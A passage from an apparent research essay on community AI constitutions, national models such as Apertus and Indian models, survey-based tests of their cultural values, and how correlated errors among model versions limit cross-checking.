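Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model obeyed its constitution. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model followed its constitution, one principle at a time. They trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on 11,230 conversations, using principles drawn at random from 58 that Anthropic had published. The trained model and the version they had started from then answered the same 300 new prompts. For each principle, another copy of Llama 3 chose which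 of the two answers followed it better.

The trained model won an average of 45.5 percent of the comparisons across all 58 principles, so the judge slightly preferred the model that was not trained on the constitution. The trained model did best on avoiding aggression, at 62.7 percent, and won 56 to 58 percent on four principles about cultural sensitivity. It won 34.3 percent on respect for human rights and 28.7 percent on universal equality.

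Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that models follow specific prohibitions better than positive, abstract ideals. The pattern has exceptions, including the lowest-scoring principle, a prohibition about ethical sensitivity. The prompts may explain part of the pattern, because they came from a dataset about harmful requests. Training on such requests could make a model more guarded, which would help it avoid aggression but make it less friendly. The trained model won only 25.7 percent of the comparisons on friendliness. It was also small, and its training left out the phase of criticism and revision.

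If the finding holds for larger models, a community would do better with "Do not advise a young adult to deceive her parents" than with "Respect elders". But in the same study, the odds that a judge chose the answer people had preferred were 27 percent higher when it used positively worded principles. A community may have to choose between the wording that best expresses what it wants and the wording a model is most likely to follow.

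These tests also depend on how a model interprets the principles. *Reflect* (2026) scores answers against each principle in a constitution, again using a language model as the judge. If the judge and the trained model both interpret "respect" as courtesy, the trained model will score well even in a community where the word means deference.

### Living constitutions and the Danish example

National projects could write a constitution through a more permanent process than a single vote. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose such a process for sovereign AI models in *Living constitutions*, with Denmark as their example. They argue that a country without its own constitution would be left, at best, with the norms of the companies that build the leading models. The evidence on inheritance supports this claim, at least for subjects that the country's other training data don't cover.

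In their proposal, citizens suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers decides on them. Each provision then has one of three labels:

- A settled provision is one that nobody materially objects to after deliberation. Beltoft and colleagues expect most of the text to fall here, and they would treat human rights as settled from the start.
- A contested provision has a main version and one or more minority versions, with a record of who proposed each and why. The disagreement must be about values, persist after informed discussion and belong to a recognisable group.
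- An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question open until someone uses the model, for instance when it operates in several countries with conflicting laws.

For a first draft, Beltoft and colleagues suggest starting from existing Danish and European sources. One is a 2016 survey of 300,000 Danes, who ranked the welfare society, freedom, trust, equality in law and gender equality highest. Another is the professional ethics of doctors, journalists and social workers, who have dealt with many of the situations a public-sector model will face. Danish and EU law would set the minimum requirements.

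The contested label addresses a weakness of the American experiment, which left out divisive statements. Suppose most Danes on the committee want the model to put the young woman's choice first, while a religious minority wants it to encourage her to hear her parents out. The constitution could keep both versions, and later committees would see whether the same minority lost every time.

The label doesn't determine what the model should tell her, though. Beltoft and colleagues leave that to the people who train and deploy it, and suggest that the model might present both views, follow the main version by default or refer the question to a person. Unless the builders make that choice explicitly and train the model to follow it, the model will answer as the base model tends to.

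Beltoft and colleagues assume that builders can align a model to a document. They simulated the drafting process with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers, but didn't train a model. Even when 55 percent of the citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions, no more than a tenth of the constitution's provisions were harmful in at least 95 percent of the runs. When the hostile citizens flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the process tolerated 80 percent of them, although many good proposals got stuck in the queue.

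Much of this robustness comes from assuming that every developer is honest. When at least three quarters of citizens were hostile, constitutions stayed almost free of harmful provisions if developers held 75 percent of the seats, but consisted almost entirely of harmful ones if developers held 25 percent or less. A country that wanted this protection would have to give developers most of the seats, leaving citizens in the minority. The simulation also assumes that each provision is either harmful or not and that honest members can usually tell which, whereas honest people may disagree about what counts as harm in arranged marriage.

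### Apertus and the Swiss charter

Switzerland has gone further and trained a model, Apertus, on a national set of principles. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre. They trained it from scratch, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) attributes the decision to train from scratch partly to a new public supercomputer and partly to a wish to keep control of the technology. Apertus therefore has no foreign base model, although this does not establish that it is independent.

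Apertus's developers wrote the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles that draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and respect for cultural diversity. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. Among those who did not answer neutrally, an average of 97.3 percent agreed with each article. The lowest figure was 92.6 percent, for the article about not giving licensed professional advice.

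Agreement is this high partly because the articles are so general. Few people would object to "Preventing Harm" or "Resolving Value Conflicts". The survey covered the principles but not cases, and residents who support both of these articles may still disagree about the young woman's marriage.

The charter reached the model mainly through preference optimization. Only 226 of the roughly 4.2 million supervised fine-tuning examples were about the charter. About 299,000 came from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that had made models more neutral in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment.

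For the next stage, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, to separate ideologically controversial prompts from the rest. It matched volunteers' labels 73 percent of the time. Adding prompts from two other datasets brought the controversial set to about 73,000. Five Llama and Qwen models wrote candidate answers, and Apertus wrote ten for each prompt. For controversial prompts, the developers gave Qwen3-32B the whole charter and told it to rate each answer from 1 to 9 without thinking or explaining. Each answer's reward was the share of Apertus's ten answers whose ratings it matched or beat, so matching or beating nine earned 0.9. A reward model built on Llama scored the answers to uncontroversial prompts.

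Qwen, Alibaba's Chinese model, interpreted the Swiss charter, helped decide which questions the charter applied to and wrote some of the answers. Where the text permits several readings, Qwen's reading shaped the reward. Apertus doesn't necessarily have Alibaba's values as a result, since the charter limits what a judge can reasonably prefer. The developers tested Qwen as a judge by having it write progressively worse versions of a good answer and checking that its ratings fell. This shows that Qwen rates poor answers lower, but not that it interprets "Autonomy and Personal Boundaries" as people in Zurich or Lugano would.

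Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that the first version reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems, despite the charter and the training from scratch. Public AI, a service that hosts the model, says in its announcement *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* that version 1.5 "strengthens adherence" to the charter.

### What a written text lets people check

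Outsiders can raise these objections to Apertus because its developers published the charter, the judge's instructions and the training data. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website, outsiders can reproduce all of it. Another team could have a different model score the same answers and see which scores change.

People can read a constitution, cite it and argue with it, as Beltoft and colleagues point out, and defenders of constitutions consider this their main advantage over preference data. A Swiss voter can object to Article 8, and a religious minority can notice that no article mentions parents. Neither could learn much from reading 100,000 pairs of answers, which reflect the raters' values without stating them. Auditors can also test a model against a written principle, as Kyrychenko and colleagues did.

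This is a strong argument for writing the principles down, even if the model follows them imperfectly. But people can't tell from the text alone how the judge will read it. Courts have the same problem, and they reduce it by publishing decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares models to judges and argues for combining general principles with decided cases, because each case narrows what a rule can mean. He and colleagues also note that AI constitutions lack the records of debate that help courts interpret a law.

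A community could attach fifty decided cases to the principle "respect elders", including cases about an arranged marriage and a grandmother who disagrees. This would take far less work than making 100,000 comparisons. The community could hold back another twenty decided cases and use them to test two judges built on different base models. If both judges decided those cases as the community's members had, the choice of judge would matter less. If the judges disagreed, the community would know before training which principle to rewrite.

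## Whether national and regional models share their publics' values

Most national and regional models have no charter or public constitution. Their builders train them on local text and example answers, and hope the models will learn local values along with the language. Researchers can check whether this happens by asking a model the questions that survey organisations ask the public.

They often take those questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have run in seven rounds since 1981. Interviewers ask representative samples of people in each country hundreds of questions about religion, family, trust and politics. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey's measures to map national cultures. Eight cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion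 and national pride, and the other two are short indices.

To draw the map, researchers average each country's answers, put the averages on a common scale and use principal component analysis to find the two weighted sums that spread the countries out most. One sum runs from traditional values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. Researchers place a model on the same map using its answers to the same questions.

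In the most direct test of regional models so far, Agarwal and colleagues used the map to compare six models built for Indian users with six global ones, including Llama, Gemma and GPT-4o. They asked each question 100 times. India is in the corner of the map for traditional and survival values. No model fell in that corner, whether the researchers asked in English, asked in Hindi or told the model to answer as an average person in India.

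When the six Indian models were prompted in plain English, their answers were all further from Indians' answers than the average American's were. Under some of the other prompts, Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam, was closer to Indians than the average American is. But Mistral 3.1, the French model that Sarvam adapted to make Sarvam-M, was even closer.

### Measuring a lean between two publics

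The map reduces a country to one point. For a more detailed comparison, Agarwal and colleagues took 94 questions on which Indians and Americans had given clearly different answers to the Pew Research Center's international surveys. They compared the full spread of answers, using a similarity score of 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. That distance is 0 when two groups answer in identical proportions and 1 when they have no answers in common. The lean is then

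(similarity to India − similarity to US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and US).

The denominator is the distance between the two publics, which is also the largest value the numerator can take. Similarly, if two cities are 200 kilometres apart, a town can't be 300 kilometres nearer to one than to the other. A score of +1 means that a model leans as far as possible towards Indian opinion, and −1 as far as possible towards American opinion.

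One of the questions was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country.

| Answer (%) | Indians | Americans | Llama 3.1 | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30 | 4 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Somewhat good | 23 | 13 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Somewhat bad | 11 | 19 | under 1 | 1 |
| Very bad | 17 | 63 | 99 | 98 |
| Refused | 19 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

These rounded figures give Sarvam-M a similarity of about 0.23 to Indian opinion and 0.59 to American opinion, a difference of −0.36. The two publics have a similarity of 0.48, so the lean is −0.36 divided by 0.52 (1 − 0.48), or about −0.7. Over all 94 questions, Sarvam-M's average lean was −0.22, or 22 percent towards the United States. The model's answers don't fully match American opinion either, since more than a third of Americans gave an answer other than "very bad".

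All the global models in this test leaned towards American opinion, as did three of the Indian models, Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda. The other three, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, were close to neutral, but this may be weak evidence of their values. A model that chose among the five answers on military rule at random would appear to lean strongly towards India, scoring about 0.86 for similarity to Indians and 0.54 for similarity to Americans. The three neutral models also had the lowest scores of the Indian models on a test of Indian customs, so they may have been guessing on some of the opinion questions too.

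### What adaptation changed

Four of the Indian models were trained from global models that are also in the study, so comparing their scores can show what the local training changed. In the table, "similarity" is how close a model's answers are to public opinion on the 94 questions. "Customs" is accuracy on 46 multiple-choice questions about India, where guessing gives 0.25, and "etiquette" is accuracy on 29 Indian social situations, where guessing gives 0.33.

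| Base → Indian model | Similarity to Indians | Similarity to Americans | Customs | Etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.36 → 0.36 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.48 → 0.38 |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.35 |

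The study's opinion scores are more favourable to local adaptation than its overall conclusion that regional training fails to bring models into line with Indian values. All four models ended up closer to Indian opinion than their base models were, by 0.11 to 0.36. They also moved closer to American opinion, but for three of them this move was smaller, so their lean towards the United States nearly disappeared or reversed slightly. The fourth model, Sarvam-M, leaned more towards the United States than its base did, but the increase was only from 0.10 to 0.11 before the researchers adjusted for the distance between Indian and American opinion.

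Some of the gain may come from models becoming less certain. Publics are divided, so a model that spreads its answers will usually match any public better than a model that puts 98 percent on a single option. Asking Llama 3.1 the questions in Hindi instead of English had a similar effect without any training. Its similarity to Indians rose from 0.41 to 0.53, and its similarity to Americans rose from 0.55 to 0.64.

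Only Aryabhatta scored higher than its base model on customs. Sarvam-M fell from 0.81 to 0.79, a difference of about one question out of 46. Agarwal and colleagues mark this drop as statistically significant, but they asked each question 120 times, and repeating the same 46 questions doesn't provide a larger sample of Indian customs.

The fall in etiquette scores, from 0.61 to 0.35, is harder to dismiss. In one situation, Emily passes the salt with her left hand at a friend's house in India. Mistral correctly judged this unacceptable, while Sarvam-M consistently accepted it. When the question included the local rule, Sarvam-M improved to 0.64, still well below Mistral's 0.78. Sarvam-M had therefore lost some of its ability to apply a rule, as well as some of its knowledge of which rule applied.

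The researchers compared every Indian model with the chat version of its base, although builders often start from the pretrained-only version. They argue that this is fair for knowledge, because chat training adds few facts. It is less fair for opinions, which chat training can change a lot. When builders started from the pretrained-only version, the table can't separate the effect of local training from the effect of leaving out the original maker's chat training.

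### Writing with Indian users

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the models as writing assistants, because answering survey questions is an unusual use of a chatbot. They asked 115 Indians to write short pieces on a favourite festival, food and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote alone, and the rest received suggestions as they typed from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M with an instruction that the user was Indian.

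Essays written with Sarvam-M were slightly more similar to the unassisted Indian essays than essays written with GPT-4o were (0.575 against 0.559 on a measure of similarity in meaning). But 92 percent of the foods and public figures that Sarvam-M suggested first were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It did better on festivals, usually suggesting Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, however, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, a common way to celebrate Independence Day in the United States.

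With the added instruction, all of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were Indian, but it still described them like a travel brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". The essays were no closer to unassisted Indian writing than those produced with Sarvam-M without the instruction. This is a clear case of surface diversity, because one line in a prompt changed every reference but barely changed the outlook on them.

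### Results from other countries

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in the languages of six countries. The questions came from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams, which measure knowledge of a country rather than agreement with its people. Two of the models were adaptations of Llama 3, and both did slightly worse than Llama 3 in the language their makers had trained them for. Thailand's Typhoon scored 45.8 percent on the Thai exam, against 47.1 for Llama 3. AI Sweden's Nordic model scored 61.4 percent in Norwegian, against 62.4. These gaps amount to about three questions and one question, so local training made no clear difference.

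The Korean results give more support to local development. HyperClovaX, which the Korean company Naver trained mainly on Korean text, scored 71.7 percent on the Korean exam. Large models from France's Mistral and China's Alibaba scored 57.2 and 55.9 percent. GPT-4o beat all three with 87.6 percent.

Chae and colleagues also had native speakers rate the models' answers to questions about local life from 1 to 5. In Thai, Typhoon scored higher than Llama 3 for fluency (3.0 against 1.0) but lower for fitting Thai norms (3.0 against 3.5). The fluency gain is large and easy to believe, but the difference in cultural fit is doubtful. The study had only 15 raters for all six countries, and those who rated Llama 3's Thai gave it the lowest possible mark for fluency but an above-average one for cultural fit.

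Yao and colleagues compared much newer models with the people they had surveyed in four Asian countries. Nine were general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and five were regional, including a recent SEA-LION built on Qwen. The researchers also made 22 versions of Qwen 3.5 by training it with LoRA on cultural data for one country at a time, using 222 to 2,060 examples. They gave each model the same values questionnaire as the participants and measured how far its scores were from the average of the full national sample.

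Models, including the regional and fine-tuned ones, gave answers closer to the participants' when asked to play a member of the culture. Even then, all three kinds of model remained much further from the full sample than a random subset of the participants was. This comparison is demanding because each subset is drawn from the full sample. The unadapted 27-billion-weight Qwen is not among the models listed, so the results don't show how much the cultural training improved it.

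The pattern of the models' errors is more informative than their size. The models' answers varied less between age groups, sexes and regions than the participants' did, and they matched adults under 45 better than older ones. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Malay and Indian residents better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models also understated differences between countries, placing different cultures close together near the middle of almost every scale. Such a model will seem best aligned with whichever country holds moderate views.

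SEA-LION did better in the earlier Singapore study by Tan and colleagues, where it was the most accurate of seven chat models before any further training. Regional training seems to produce models that can outperform other chat models but still fall well short of real people.

### How well the findings hold up

Yao and colleagues found almost as much difference between groups within a country as between countries, so the single point for India on the map describes few Indians well. This weakens the claim that Americans are closer to Indian values than Indian models are. It matters less for the opinion test, which uses the full distribution of answers. For example, 53 percent of Indians called military rule good and 28 percent called it bad, but Sarvam-M almost always gave an answer that only 17 percent chose.

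The format of a question can also affect a model's answers more than nationality affects people's. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These trivial changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation of the answers from 15 countries.

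Option order can't explain the lean towards American opinion, because Agarwal and colleagues averaged their results over as many as 24 orders. Wording is a bigger problem, particularly for the map. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative could move a model by up to 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. But with neutral instructions, all ten models they could place, including four from China, were in the self-expression half of the map, and India is in the other half. The general Western lean therefore holds, but a ranking of Mistral above Sarvam-M by distance from India may not.

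Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place the one model aimed at Arabic speakers, AceGPT, because it refused too many of the questions. Refusals can also hide local opinions that Arabic models sometimes encode. Agarwal and colleagues avoided refusals in the opinion test by counting only the probabilities of the permitted answers. With this method, a model that would normally set out the arguments about military rule appears 98 percent opposed to it.

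Forcing a model to choose can create a preference. When Khan and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, it favoured some nationalities over others. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. The 98 percent figure may therefore exaggerate how one-sided Sarvam-M would be in conversation. This objection doesn't apply to the writing study, where the model suggested a barbecue without being forced to choose.

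Good results on a few topics are also weak evidence about the rest. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by six dimensions of culture, such as individualism and attitudes to authority. When they used only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the original ones barely better than chance, both for human survey data and for models imitating each country. A model whose answers about religion match those of Indians could still give advice about a daughter's scholarship that few Indian families would find familiar. Despite these problems, Khan and colleagues don't consider such tests fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their methods in advance, so that nobody can pick the format that gives the most striking result.

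Many of the models are also small or old. The Indian ones have between 7 and 24 billion weights, and two of them descend from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Agarwal and colleagues defend testing them by arguing that companies are already building larger models in the same way. Yao and colleagues' results with 2026 models make it unlikely that the gap between models and publics is due only to the models' age. It is less certain that adaptation still damages a model's grasp of etiquette, because that finding rests mostly on Sarvam-M, and none of these studies tested a community version as large as humain-m3.

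The hardest objection to answer is that a community may not want its model to match the majority. An Indian developer could know that most Indians who gave an opinion approved of military rule and still prefer a model that defends elected government. Or the developer might want a model that presents the main views or adapts to the person asking. A model's distance from a survey average doesn't show whether its developer deliberately made such a choice or the model failed to learn local opinion.

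Sarvam-M's answer on military rule looks more inherited than chosen, because it is nearly identical to that of Llama 3.1, an American company's model that was not built for India. But many builders would choose the same answer, so the resemblance isn't proof. The results on etiquette and writing are stronger evidence of inheritance, because it is hard to imagine a community wanting its model to misjudge table manners or recommend Oprah Winfrey to people writing about their own heroes.

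### Why local training falls short

Agarwal and colleagues think the main cause is too little local text. Western internet users wrote most of the text the base models learned from, and the small amount of Hindi added to it can't outweigh that. The Korean exam partly supports this explanation for knowledge, since HyperClovaX, trained mainly on Korean text, beat the large French and Chinese models, though not GPT-4o. The evidence on values supports it less. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company appears to have trained from scratch, still leaned towards American opinion, and Chae and colleagues cite research in which models trained only on Arabic text also showed Western biases. More text in a language may not help much if little of it records how its speakers settle disagreements.

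Alternatively, the examples may have been local only in language. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages, and had little original Hindi to add. One native source was a set of about 6,000 how-to articles. If an English answer tells a daughter to follow her own dreams, its translation teaches the model to give the same advice in Hindi.

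Translation can't fully explain the gap, though. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned some models on survey answers from people in the target country, and a substantial gap remained. But they kept only the country's most common answer to each question, which taught the models to ignore the disagreement that a faithful copy of the public would include.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is too weak to overcome pretraining. This is the least convincing of the three explanations, because in the targeted training experiments, small sets of relevant examples changed one model's stance on immigration and brought others closer to Singaporeans' survey answers. However, the Singapore training did little to improve the explanations the models gave in their own words.

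The Indian models' builders mostly taught them languages and general skills. A model can learn to summarise a Hindi news story or explain a recipe without changing its answers about military rule. On this account, the models lacked training on the questions where Indian and American opinion differ, and more translated data of the same kind would not have helped.

To test this, researchers could train separate copies of one base model, each on the same amount of a different kind of data: translated instructions, instructions written by Indians, or Indians' answers to value conflicts. They could then repeat the comparison after continued pretraining on Hindi text. None of these studies did this, so an Indian developer with a limited budget still has to guess whether to collect more Hindi text or pay people to write a few thousand answers.

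## Whether community versions make the same mistakes

Two versions of one base model can give opposite advice about the daughter's scholarship and still share an error about a drug interaction. Each community wrote examples about family duty, but neither tried to correct the drug error because nobody there knew about it. Training on other subjects might still remove the error from one version by chance.

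Versions can share flaws in reasoning as well as false beliefs. The cognitive biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. Two versions can also both treat a moral question as a purely practical one. Suppose a user asks for an efficient weekly timetable for a live-in maid and leaves her no day off. One version replies in Arabic with a blessing and the other in Indonesian with a respectful form of address, but both write the timetable without mentioning the missing day off, even though each community may have firm views on how employers should treat servants.

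### How often two versions fail together

Take a set of yes-or-no questions and score each model 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The error correlation r is the ordinary correlation between the two models' scores. If each model is wrong with probability p, its scores have variance p(1 − p), so the covariance between the two models is r × p(1 − p). That covariance also equals the probability that both are wrong minus p², which gives

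probability that both are wrong = p² + r × p(1 − p).

The table applies this to versions that are each wrong 10 percent of the time. The values of r are illustrative and weren't measured in community versions.

| Error correlation r | Both versions wrong | Second version right when the first is wrong | Independent judgments that twenty versions are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 20 |
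| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 1 |

If the versions' errors were independent, a user who checked one version's answers against another's would catch nine mistakes in ten. If the errors correlate at r = 0.6, the check catches just over a third, and the user takes the versions' agreement on the rest as confirmation.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models with different error rates, p₁ and p₂:

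probability that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Lower accuracy can therefore cancel out the benefit of greater independence. Suppose a community checks its version, which is wrong 10 percent of the time, against a less closely related model, with r = 0.3 instead of 0.6. If that model is wrong 25 percent of the time, both are wrong on 6.4 percent of questions, the same as before.

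### What a vote among versions is worth

The hope that many versions will correct one another's mistakes rests on a result from 1785. The French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and vote independently, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Twenty-one independent models that are each wrong 10 percent of the time would produce a wrong majority about once in 740,000 questions.

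The last column of the table shows how quickly correlation erodes this. Averaging n independent judgments divides the variance of a single judgment by n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, so the n judgments are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For twenty versions at r = 0.6, that is 20 ÷ 12.4, or about 1.6. Adding versions hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 1.67 here.

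Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine models from seven developers make the same mistakes. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, about the same as the best single model's 71.8 percent. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. But Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are answers that a large minority of people would also give.

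The effective number is also only a summary. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it describes the variance of an average and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) adds that an average correlation can hide a model's independence when it is concentrated in a few cases. A version trained on Javanese text might repeat nearly all of its base model's errors and still be the only one of the twenty that understands a Javanese inheritance dispute. It would add almost nothing to the effective number, although it would be the most useful version for a Javanese family in such a dispute.

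### Why shared parts lead to shared failures

Economists and computer scientists study this problem as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term borrows from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool, and each can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm often gets the second name on the list, when a fresh ranking of its own might have found someone better. Under some conditions, each firm does best by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would make better hires on average if neither used it.

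A later analysis, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem serious. Communities that ask their models about medicines don't compete for an answer the way firms compete for a candidate, so the danger for them is simply that their models could all make the same mistake.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with common components fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if failures were independent. For two versions with p = 0.1 and r = 0.6, this ratio would be 6.4. Training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio on three datasets. Building systems on the same pretrained model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers. Failures overlapped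 more when the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained model than when they fine-tuned the model itself. This gives some reason to expect that continued pretraining would reduce the overlap between two community versions' failures more than a system prompt would. However, the experiments used much smaller and older models, and the systems built on one model often had different tasks.

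Some of these failures come from missing data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a rare group that happens to be absent from a shared training set. Every model trained on that set can fail on the whole group while scoring well overall, because nothing in the data distinguishes its members. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed doesn't fix this, because a new seed can only help with errors that depend on chance during training.

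If a disease common in one river valley hardly appears in Llama's pretraining text, dozens of Llama versions may fail to recognise it. The valley's community can correct its own version by adding the missing text. Its neighbours' versions will still have the gap unless someone shares the data.

### Measurements of shared errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, which covered 71 models, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared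 with 13 percent by chance.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not values of r, which depends on how often both models are wrong on the same question. Two models might rarely miss the same question but always choose the same wrong option when they do.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, after allowing for other characteristics, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. An architecture is the layout of a network, and models can share one without sharing any trained weights, so the 8-point figure probably understates the effect of a shared base model. More accurate models also agreed more on their remaining errors, even when they came from different companies.

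One pair of models on Helm resembles a base model and its descendant. Meta built an image-reading Llama 3.2 model from its text-only Llama 3.1, and when both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97 percent of the time. Adding image processing changes a model's text answers much less than training on a trillion tokens of Arabic would, so 97 percent is an extreme case. Another pair, one model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong, though they have no publicly known connection, and users can't always tell from the names which models are related.

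Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty employers ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the employers used different language models, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the agreement may not all be shared error.

The figures are higher for forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The errors of any two models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the correlations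 almost unchanged.

These figures probably overstate how similar the models' reasoning is. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models face the same outcome, so their errors are correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. Two people who picked random numbers between 40 and 60 percent would have an error correlation of about 0.99 on questions that came out "yes" half the time. Real forecasts vary more, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The human comparison doesn't correct for this because it comes from a different study with different questions. The shared tendency to overestimate is better evidence of a common flaw, although it comes from three models that are now several generations old.

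Other tests show more moderate overlap. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), correlations among five models' successes and failures on 500 calculation problems ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The paper concludes that the models share only some of their failures and that combining models could still be more reliable than using one.

### How much agreement to expect

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that none of these results has a single correct interpretation. Models agree "too much" when they agree more than independent models would, so the answer depends on how a researcher defines independence. This criticism affects the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also co-wrote.

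The main complication is that questions differ in difficulty. Suppose two models never miss the easiest 80 percent of questions, and each misses half of the rest, independently of the other. Each model is then wrong on 10 percent of all questions, and both are wrong on 5 percent. The formula gives r = 0.44, although the models have no flaw in common.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement and made it slightly negative for some pairs. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of independence can explain any pattern of agreement.

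But the researchers found a problem with this correction too. OpenAI's models seemed to have no excess agreement when analysed alone, but it appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own failures, so it can mistake a blind spot shared by every model in the sample for a hard question. A researcher who tested only versions of Llama could therefore conclude that they err independently even if they had all inherited the same mistakes.

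Kohli measured difficulty from another source, the amount of disagreement among the 100 people who answered each question. This explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. So shared difficulty accounts for some of the shared errors, but models also make the same errors on questions that people don't find especially hard.

Whatever causes two models to make the same mistake, the damage is the same for a user who relies on them to check each other. But the cause matters to a community deciding how to respond, because switching to another base model might help if the base model introduced the error but won't if the question is hard for everyone.

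### The missing measurement for community versions

A direct test would compare versions that share a base model with versions that don't, using the same questions so that difficulty affects both groups equally. No published study appears to have measured how strongly errors correlate among different communities' versions of one base model.

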